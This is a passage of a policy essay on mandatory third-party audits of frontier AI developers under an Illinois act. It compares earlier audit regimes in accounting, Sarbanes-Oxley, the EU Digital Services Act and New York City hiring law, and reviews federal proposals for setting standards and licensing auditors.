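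The inconsistency would be worse in comprehensive audits. The three auditors at least agreed on what each developer had promised and how many investigations were late. If they had been asked instead to decide whether a day was quick enough, one might have called all three developers inadequate because a thief can copy model weights in an hour, while another might have called them all adequate because most alerts are false alarms.

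### What to publish beside the count

Pellam's auditor could remove most of the confusion by publishing a fuller finding:

> Pellam promised to investigate every alert about its model weights within one day, and did so for 1,960 of 2,000 alerts. Of the 40 late investigations, 24 were less than a day late, 15 were between one and seven days late, and one was more than a week late. We treat a delay of a day or more as material. We checked every alert in the system's log.

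If the other auditors did the same, readers could apply a single cut-off to all three developers. Counting delays of more than a week would give 1 for Pellam, 1 for Ostrey and 3 for Lanning. Counting delays of a day or more would give 16, 16 and 48. With either cut-off, Lanning would have three times as many delays as each of the other two.

Publishing the cut-off alone would help less, because readers would learn that they couldn't compare 16 with 3 but still wouldn't know which developer had done better. They also need the smaller departures, at least as totals.

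The last sentence of Pellam's finding matters because auditors also differ in how thoroughly they check. Suppose all three auditors had used the cut-off of more than a week, but those of Ostrey and Lanning had each checked a random sample of 200 alerts instead of the full log. Ostrey's auditor would have had a 90% chance of missing its one serious delay, and Lanning's about a 73% chance of missing all three of its serious delays (0.9³). Lanning would probably have received a clean report, while Pellam's more thorough auditor reported a material deviation.

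Auditors should therefore state their assurance level. "We found no serious delays in a sample of 200" deserves much less confidence than "there were no serious delays among all 2,000". The Illinois act doesn't require an assurance level, but it does require a description of methods, and a careful auditor would include the level there, along with the cut-off and the sample size. Developers can redact parts of the published report, but they would struggle to justify hiding a cut-off as a trade secret.

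These disclosures can't correct for a weak promise. If Ostrey had promised to investigate alerts within a month, its report might have looked better than Pellam's with either cut-off. A shared safety standard would help by giving every developer the same deadline.

In a comprehensive audit, disclosure would help less, because the details that readers need are often ones that the developer has to keep secret.

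### Damage to reputations

If the auditors published only their counts, a newspaper could truthfully report that Pellam had sixteen times as many material deviations as Ostrey. Pellam might lose customers and face awkward questions from investors, even though its security was no worse than Ostrey's. The trade groups could fairly complain about that.

The Illinois act allows Pellam to respond by hiring Ostrey's auditor the following year. If other developers did the same, strict auditors would lose their clients and the counts would fall without anyone investigating alerts faster. The public could then be left with lenient auditors long after the unfair damage to Pellam's reputation had faded, which might take only a year. This is a stronger reason to worry about inconsistent audits than the embarrassment of a few large companies.

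The claim that the findings wouldn't inform anyone is exaggerated, because the auditor has to explain each material deviation as well as count it. Ostrey's single deviation might turn out to be that an alert about a possible theft of its newest model went unopened for nine days because the only person responsible was on holiday. Readers would learn something important from that, however many deviations other auditors had counted.

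Developers can also defend themselves in the public summary of the findings, which they write. Pellam could explain there that its auditor used a strict cut-off. The act's ban on misleading statements about compliance might stop Ostrey from advertising that it was sixteen times as careful as Pellam, if Ostrey knew the comparison was false.

Publishing an audit is meant to damage some reputations. Lanning left 120 alerts waiting longer than it had promised, and its customers have good reason to think less of it. The objection is valid only where a developer's reputation suffers because of its choice of auditor rather than its conduct. In a policy-compliance audit, publishing the cut-off and the full counts would prevent most such damage. In a comprehensive audit, a developer's reputation might still suffer because of its auditor's choice of words, as Corvane's could.

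OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill even though they have prominent reputations to lose. They may expect good reports, so their support doesn't show how other developers would fare. But it suggests they thought the benefits outweighed the risk of an unfair finding.

### Whether to wait for a standard

The trade groups wanted Illinois to study the problem before requiring any audits. CCIA pointed to Virginia and Connecticut as states that had taken this approach. It said Illinois should first establish whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent, and whether it needed to license them. NetChoice wanted any audit requirement to take effect only after such a study and once the missing foundations were in place.

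These are sensible questions, but a study can't answer all of them in advance. Nobody will know how far AI auditors disagree until several have audited similar developers. The Consumer Technology Association suggested a different delay, in which Illinois would wait to see how the laws in California and New York worked. Waiting would have taught Illinois little about audits, because neither law requires them.

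Illinois did allow some time to prepare. Edly-Allen's first version of the bill would have started the audits in January 2027, and the amendments moved the date to January 2028. In practice, auditors may have longer. The duty to follow a published policy also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who arrived that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Since the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first reports with substantial findings may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

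The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects an audit requirement to stimulate the growth of auditing expertise and standards. This is plausible, because an accounting firm has little reason to hire AI researchers and write a detailed audit method while only one or two developers want an audit. It has much more reason once the law requires every large developer to buy one each year. If states all waited for a standard before requiring audits, and auditors all waited for customers before developing one, there might never be either. Whether demand has produced good standards in other fields has to be checked against the history of earlier audit requirements.

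NetChoice anticipated this reply, writing, "This is not a complaint that the market needs time to develop." It objected that the bill included no process for creating the missing rules. That is largely true, since the act doesn't direct anyone to write auditing standards. The state's emergency management agency could issue guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as the NYU centre recommends, but the guidance wouldn't be binding. From 2029 the agency must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act. It could use the report to propose a common rule on materiality, though auditors may already have adopted different practices by then.

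Starting early does risk entrenching weak requirements. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but worried that modest requirements might "get locked in as the long-term norm", Schweikert reported. Iwry was talking about the new state laws in general, but the problem could be worse for audits under the Illinois act, which requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and practices. If most auditors in 2028 ignore delays of less than a week, that cut-off could become the accepted practice because they used it first. An auditor who wanted to count shorter delays in 2030 would then have to justify departing from it, and developers would have a reason to hire someone else.

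Delaying mandatory audits wouldn't necessarily prevent weak practices from becoming normal. Developers already commission voluntary reviews and negotiate what the reviewers may see and publish, so habits will form with or without a legal requirement. Voluntary reviews might produce even weaker habits, because a developer can end a review it dislikes. Illinois could reduce the risk by requiring auditors, from the first year, to publish their cut-offs and the full count of departures. If a lenient cut-off became normal, readers could at least see how many departures it left out.

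## What earlier mandatory audits in other fields show

The trade groups want a standard first and audits afterwards. In the 1930s, Congress required audits of company accounts before there was an agreed standard. Legislators have since ordered audits of internal controls, online platforms and hiring software, each with different rules missing. The gaps caused confusion in all four cases, but the most serious failures mostly had other causes.

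### Company accounts in the 1930s

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require companies listed on a stock exchange to file audited accounts every year.

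Accountants had few agreed rules for drawing up those accounts. Their professional body adopted six short ones in 1934, including one against counting a profit before the sale was made. These left most questions open, such as how quickly to write off the cost of a factory. Accountants also had some guidance on how to carry out an audit, but it was only advice.

Two honest companies could therefore report very different profits, and an auditor could have approved both. Suppose each buys one barrel of oil for $10 and later another for $14, then sells a barrel for $20. A company that assumes it sold the older barrel reports a profit of $10, while one that assumes it sold the newer barrel reports $6.

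The SEC had the power to write accounting rules, but it left most of that work to accountants. In April 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if the methods behind them lacked "substantial authoritative support", even if the company had disclosed those methods. This put pressure on accountants to write standards that could provide such support. A committee of the profession issued 51 bulletins between 1939 and 1959, and in 1973 an independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, took over the work.

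The rules for auditing improved after a scandal. In December 1938, about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, turned out not to exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork for the goods in the company's warehouses but never inspected the goods themselves, because accepted practice didn't require it. Within months the profession told auditors to attend stock counts. In 1941 the SEC made auditors state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase that NetChoice objected to in the Illinois act. The profession had no written set of standards under that name, and its members didn't approve one until 1948.

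Some of the inconsistency remains. When Congress introduced a tax credit for investment in 1962, the accounting profession's rule-making board told companies to spread the benefit over several years. Some of the largest accounting firms refused to enforce this, the SEC accepted both methods, and the board backed down in 1964. American companies may still choose either way of counting the barrels of oil, as long as they disclose which they use, so that investors can adjust for it. Readers of AI audits could do the same if auditors published their cut-offs.

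This history is the best evidence that audits can begin long before anyone has finished a standard, but accountants started with advantages that AI auditors lack. Most large listed companies already hired auditors before 1933, so Congress was extending an established practice. Accountants could measure in money, but nobody has a common unit for the risk of a catastrophe. The SEC could reject a company's accounts, and investors could sue an accountant who had certified false ones, whereas Illinois has no penalty for a careless auditor.

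It is also hard to show how much the early requirements helped. The economist George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared companies that had published their sales before 1934 with companies that the new law forced to do so, and found no measurable benefit to investors. Benston was testing disclosure as a whole, and many of the companies already had auditors, so the result is weak evidence about audits alone. But it is a reason not to assume that the requirement worked just because it lasted.

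### Internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress extended audits of companies' accounts to cover the controls behind them. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess their company's internal controls over its accounts, and at larger companies an auditor must give a separate opinion on them. A typical control is a rule that the employee who approves payments can't also add new suppliers to the system. These audits began with financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

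Auditors already had criteria for judging internal controls, since most companies used a general framework published in 1992, but they had no tested rule for how much work was enough. The PCAOB, the regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, adopted its first standard for audits of these controls in March 2004, only months before the audits began. The standard defined a material weakness as a fault that created a more than "remote" chance of a material error in the accounts, so an auditor who took "remote" literally had to test many minor controls. Auditors had also just seen Arthur Andersen collapse and knew that the new regulator would inspect their files, so few wanted to risk testing too little.

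The costs were much higher than officials had expected. In 2003 the SEC predicted an average of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. In March 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million for the auditor. These were large companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, and their finance directors had a reason to report high costs, but the SEC's estimate was still far too low.

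In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard. In the new version, it told auditors to begin with the parts of the accounts most likely to contain a serious error, and to concentrate on the controls that could prevent one. It also replaced the "remote" test with one of "reasonable possibility". The SEC published guidance for managers, who until then had relied heavily on the auditors' rulebook. In an SEC survey from 2009, companies subject to the audit put their average yearly cost at $2.87 million before the changes and $2.33 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. Costs would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because companies had already documented their controls.

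The audits also test the claim that adverse findings damage reputations without informing anyone. In the first year, about one company in six received an adverse opinion on its controls. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Information Uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) found no noticeable effect on share prices when companies disclosed weaknesses under section 404. Prices fell by an average of 1.8% when managers disclosed weaknesses under another section of the act, which required no audit. Investors tended to know less about the companies in this second group, so they learned more from the disclosures.

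*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that investors demanded higher returns from companies with weak controls, and lower returns after an auditor confirmed that a company had fixed them. Investors seem to have treated adverse opinions as information about the company rather than merely as a stigma, since a stigma should have lowered prices when the opinions came out. Investors read such findings professionally, though, and an AI developer's customers may react more to a headline.

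Congress never applied the audit to the smallest listed companies, and in 2010 it exempted them permanently. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls were sound, and the study estimated that their unfixed problems reduced their earnings by $719 million. The earnings estimate depends on much less certain assumptions than the fee estimate, but it suggests that even an expensive audit can cost less than going without one.

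For AI, the Sarbanes-Oxley experience suggests that a poor first auditing standard can waste a lot of money and that a regulator can correct it within about three years. The Illinois audit also covers internal controls, but the analogy is weaker there. The accountants' framework would help an auditor judge whether the right person approved a release, but not whether a safeguard against biological misuse would survive a determined attack.

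### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest of the four cases to AI. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and interference with elections, and take reasonable measures against them. Like a frontier developer with its safety policy, each company decides how to describe and limit its risks. Each must also pay for a yearly audit, in which the auditor rates compliance with each legal duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google (2025) explains in its response to one such audit. The first audit reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024.

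The auditors had rules for how to carry out the audits. The European Commission had issued a regulation on procedure, and according to KPMG, an accounting firm that audits platforms itself, 17 of the first 19 audits used the accountants' standard ISAE 3000. But nobody had settled what the platforms' duties meant. The law requires platforms to act "without undue delay" and to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content, but it doesn't specify how many hours or posts that means.

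Most auditors left those choices to the platform. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where it had any. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Meta's definition was that a person posted illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders, but found no instance where EY had called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. A decade earlier, PwC had similarly relied on Facebook's own account of its privacy programme.

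The approach caused auditors to miss problems. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on a profile of the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when a user had chosen that feed, so users had to keep choosing it. EY didn't mention the problem, and it had never set out what a real choice would require. But the reports made Meta's definitions public for the first time, so outsiders can now argue whether seven violations is too many.

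FTI Consulting, which audited X under the same law, did more. It ran published readability tests on the platform's terms to check whether they were in "clear, plain" language. The tests may not have been the best measure, but readers could see which ones FTI had used and disagree with the choice. The law's vagueness therefore didn't force auditors to adopt the company's own interpretation.

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk were the hardest to audit. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly confined themselves to procedure. They checked that a company had a documented process and had matched each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. At least three auditors recommended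 a clearer policy on when to do this, but none of them said that a particular launch should have had an assessment, because that would have meant deciding how large an impact was critical. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found little uniformity in auditors' methods and few reports of specific measurements.

### What the platform audits concluded

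KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
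| Individual duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The *Compact* magazine article *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions in 2024, probably because it includes the two services for which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

The overall opinions are close to useless. One failed duty is generally enough to make the whole opinion negative, so in 2025 about 83% of the services failed even though auditors rated only 6% of duties negative. Users can't choose between platforms using a verdict that most of them receive. The audits did confuse readers, as the trade groups predicted, but because of the rule for combining results. The ratings for each duty are much more informative. Auditors were most critical of compliance with the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about illegal content and tell them how to appeal, which 43% of the services failed in 2025. That duty is fairly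 specific. On the broader duties about systemic risk, auditors tended to attach comments to their opinions instead of failing services. KPMG attributes these comments to the broad wording of the law and sees a need for more guidance.

Auditors differed in how they treated platforms under investigation by the Commission. In 2025 X had no negative rating on any individual duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, and for that reason their auditor gave no overall opinion. The trade groups describe this inconsistency, but a standard for how platforms should protect children or elections wouldn't have prevented it, because the auditors disagreed about how to report.

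Year-to-year changes in audit results can also mislead. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative ratings in 2024, and in 2025 it had the highest share of them. Its 2025 ratings covered whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each rating to every duty within the article. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the auditor grouped the results.

### Complaints, refusals and a change of auditor

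The accounting firm Forvis Mazars asked the Commission to postpone one of its audit requirements until the second round, when auditors and platforms would have "a common understanding of the relevant criteria and standards". The European Contact Group, a coalition of the larger firms, responded to the uncertainty by advising its members that in many cases they should give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating, since the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen.

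As a result, auditors skipped the duties where an audit would have been most useful. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the central ones on systemic risk. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that EY had praised Meta's cooperation. According to Albert, auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Clearer duties might have reduced that fear but wouldn't have removed the risk, because an auditor can be wrong about a clear rule too. FTI was in the same position when it audited X, but it still gave its conclusions.

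Only FTI reached negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round. It found that X hadn't properly examined how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Most of the others had much less reason to switch, so the low number is only weak evidence that companies don't shop for lenient auditors.

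X also told the Commission that nobody could enforce the law without more guidelines. According to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA showed teeth against X*, the Commission answered that the law was enforceable as it stood, and fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the transparency rules. It based its case on X's internal documents and evidence from campaign groups.

It is hard to find a case in which an audit report made much difference to enforcement. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the committee of national regulators, lists the audit reports among the sources for its yearly review of systemic risks. Under the law, the review should identify best practices, but the board hasn't named any in two editions, and it warns companies not to treat its findings as guidance on compliance. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital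 Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission lists its sources as public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from three national regulators. It doesn't mention the audits, though it may have counted them as public evidence. The first round of audits could have contributed little on this point, because EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's main risk duties.

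### Better criteria in the third round

The criteria have improved since the first round, at least for children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors that are much more specific than the law. Under them, a platform can no longer rely on users to state their own age and should switch off location tracking for minors by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expected companies to use them as a benchmark and auditors to challenge departures from them. The Commission has also brought two voluntary codes, on hate speech and disinformation, into the audits of the companies that signed them.

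*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that by the third round, in late 2026, most companies were comparing their own child protection with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. The guidelines now give auditors an official document to support a negative conclusion, but they can't fully explain this one, because FTI had given Pornhub the same rating the year before. Pornhub still hasn't changed its policy.

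*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) calls the DSA a particularly powerful analogy for general-purpose AI, because it also imposed audits on a sensitive technology with a few dominant companies and hardly any experienced auditors. Soder and Oueslati were campaigning for mandatory assessments and wrote after only one round of DSA audits. The two cases are similar, but the later rounds make the comparison less encouraging than they suggest. It also fits comprehensive audits best, because auditing the DSA's systemic-risk duties means judging whether a company's measures are adequate, while an Illinois auditor will mostly check narrower promises.

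AI auditors would have less help from outsiders than DSA auditors do. Anyone with a phone can report a scam advertisement or notice that Instagram has not saved a setting, which is how critics could tell that EY had missed something. Nobody outside a frontier developer can see how it uses an unreleased model. But the two audit systems will soon overlap. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI must now have it audited against the DSA every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, far more than the Illinois maximum of $3 million.

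### Hiring software in New York City

New York City came closer to what the trade groups ask for, because it set the measure before it enforced the audits. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results. The city council passed it in November 2021. The city then postponed enforcement twice, until 5 July 2023, while officials went through two rounds of proposed rules, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, a page by Bryq, which sells hiring software.

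The rules specify what auditors must calculate. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool accepts 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under discrimination law.

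Few employers published their audit results or the required notices to candidates. In the law's first months, Fleischer-Black searched for results and asked lawyers and auditors for tips, but found them for only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

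Nobody knows how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors can decide that it has nothing to audit. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that is ignoring the law, so *Null Compliance* doesn't count a missing report as a violation.

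New York City did little to find out whether employers were complying with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. City officials found one possible violation at 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, but employers had little reason to expect a penalty.

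Illinois is much less likely to have this problem. Its thresholds of computing power and revenue are figures that a company can't easily reinterpret, and they cover only a few very prominent developers. Reporters and competitors would notice if one of them failed to publish an audit. The more relevant risk is that a developer in Illinois could avoid most of its audit by making few promises, much as an employer in New York avoids the audit by describing its tool as less important than it is.

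### Which problems went away

The table separates the difficulties that faded once someone wrote better rules from those that better rules didn't fix.

| Case | Faded with better rules | Lasted | Main cause of the lasting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Auditors who never looked at the stock | Audited companies that choose and pay a lenient auditor, as at Enron | Independence |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Excessive testing of minor controls | Unreported weaknesses at the smallest companies | Scope |
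| Digital Services Act | Some of the uncertainty about child safety | Shallow audits of other systemic risks | Missing standard |
| Digital Services Act | | No conclusions on duties under investigation | Scope |
| Digital Services Act | | X's replacement of a critical auditor | Independence |
| New York City | Doubt about which ratio to calculate | Very few published audits | Scope and enforcement |

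Only one of the lasting problems comes mainly from the lack of a standard. After two rounds of audits, platform auditors still had no agreed way to judge whether a company had done enough about a broad risk to society. Of the audits discussed here, theirs are the most like a comprehensive audit of an AI developer. Auditors did not solve this problem by themselves in any of these cases.

These earlier audits also give reason to doubt that demand for audits will be enough to produce good standards. Accountants wrote most of their own rules, but only after the SEC threatened to treat accounts without authoritative support as misleading. The PCAOB rewrote the standard for internal controls, and the European Commission wrote the guidelines on child safety. The most influential rule that platform auditors agreed among themselves covered when to give no conclusion, and it protected auditors more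 than it helped readers. Illinois has no body with a duty to write the missing rules, although *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes one modelled on the PCAOB.

Supervision probably also explains why auditors reacted to uncertainty in opposite ways. In 2004 they tested far too much because a new regulator was about to inspect their work. Twenty years later, many of the same firms tested platforms lightly and left the definitions to their clients, with little reason to expect a penalty. Illinois is much closer to the European case in its supervision of auditors, so an audit that finds too little is a likelier danger than the burdensome audit that the trade groups described to legislators.

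None of this shows what would have happened if legislators had waited, because in all four cases they went ahead. The closest comparison is the small American companies that Congress exempted, which seem to have lost more from the exemption than they saved. The time it takes to write rules may matter more for AI than it did for any of these industries. The Commission published its child safety guidelines less than eight months after the first platform audits came out, but AI developers now release several generations of models in a year. The rule that auditors must inspect inventory has lasted since 1939 because it applies to any kind of goods, and rules about access and evidence could last for AI for the same reason if they apply to any model.

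## Proposals for setting the standard and licensing the auditors

Several proposals would assign someone to write the rules for AI audits, which Illinois did not do. They differ on whether to set the standard first, start the audits first, or have a supervisor develop both together. They also differ on whether developers choose their own auditors, which may matter just as much.

| Order | Examples | Who writes the criteria | Who picks and pays the auditor | Part of the objection it answers |
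|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard first | Virginia's study, an industry standards body | Experts or the industry | Undecided | No agreed standard exists |
| Audit first | Illinois, the White House accord | Mostly the developer | The developer | States should wait for a standard |
| Both together | The federal FRONTIER Act | Congress in outline, auditors in detail | The developer, from a licensed list | No certified auditors exist |
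| Both together, run by the state | California's AB 1 | The legislature | The state picks | Auditors will judge similar developers differently |

### Writing the standard first

Virginia has directed a state commission to study independent verification organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of them. CCIA, one of the trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit, cited Virginia as an example to follow. But the commission is studying who might check developers, so even a good study could leave auditors with no standard for how safe a model should be.

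In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body, which could fill that gap more directly. The California Chamber of Commerce has made a general case for leaving standards to specialist organisations. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), it points out that these bring together thousands of experts, who work towards a consensus "over many years".

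At that pace, a list of tests for AI models could be out of date before the experts agreed on it, though a more general rule, such as one on who may copy model weights, could still be current. There would be no audits until the body finished, and a company that disliked the likely result would have a reason to prolong the discussion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

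*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as having four layers of checks. A company runs controls on what its models can do and how they behave, covering threats such as biological weapons and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

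The outside assessments therefore measure a company against its own controls. They can go further than checking whether the company kept its promises. If staff switched on a safety filter every day, as the policy required, but it let most attacks through, the assessor should report that the filter doesn't work. But the assessor needs to know what the filter was supposed to achieve, because one that stops 80% of attacks has failed if the company's target was 95%. If the company never set a target, the assessor has to find one elsewhere or accept the company's opinion. The two-page accord appears to leave such targets to the companies.

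The commitment also doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, omissions that Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality, and a firm might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound.

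The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms the same way. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Illinois requires a developer's safety policy to describe how it uses industry best practice, so whatever the six companies agree on could become part of the policies that Illinois auditors check.

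### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would start federal audits and develop the criteria for them at the same time. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction on 23 July and referral to two House committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in mid-September, its first support for a federal requirement of this kind. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

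The bill contains both kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly policy-compliance audit. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act. The federal auditor would have a right to question staff and examine systems, which the Illinois act doesn't mention. However, the auditor would check only the safety policy, not the developer's other statements about risk. The audit would follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", a phrase that avoids the word "standards", which NetChoice objected to in Illinois.

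Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would conduct a comprehensive audit and report at least every six months on whether the developer's policy, management and safeguards were adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, a restriction aimed partly at Illinois's law.

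### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The official benchmark for the comprehensive audit would require a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both.

Suppose a verification organisation expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and fears a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in damage. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the catastrophe is below 5% (50 ÷ 1,000). Another organisation could apply the same definition just as correctly but count only $5 billion in benefits, because customers could do most of the same work with an older model. Its limit would be 0.5%.

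Most people would probably consider even a 0.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster far too high. The benchmark also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful. Congress would give auditors a common question, but two careful auditors could still reach answers that differ by a factor of ten.

In June, two of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released an earlier and much broader version as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, CAISI, the government body that already tests some models, would have licensed the verification organisations. It would also have decided what risk was acceptable, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, whose author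 works at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organisations. CAISI could have chosen a figure for acceptable risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on a formula that requires estimates nobody can make with confidence.

### How licensing would work

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verification organisations. Each applicant would submit a plan of the tests, measures and methods it wanted to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate before granting a licence. The auditors would therefore write the detailed criteria and the government would approve them. Two organisations could get licences with different methods. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for all assessments, and the more detailed these were, the less the methods could differ.

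The bill would also improve the policy-compliance audit. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety policies within 180 days. If those requirements were specific, a developer could no longer pass its audit by promising very little.

NetChoice complained that Illinois developers would have to hire auditors who didn't exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers wouldn't have to hire a verification organisation until at least a year after the first one able to take on clients was licensed. The policy-compliance audit had no such condition and could start a year after the act became law, whether or not any firm was ready.

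In Illinois, the developer redacts the audit report before it sends officials a copy. A verification organisation would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the organisation would then have a week to say whether the planned fixes were enough.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky. The organisation could keep the licence by proving that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. These rules would give organisations a strong reason to report problems. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to see whether it reproduced the earlier findings, which could expose a careless auditor before an accident did.

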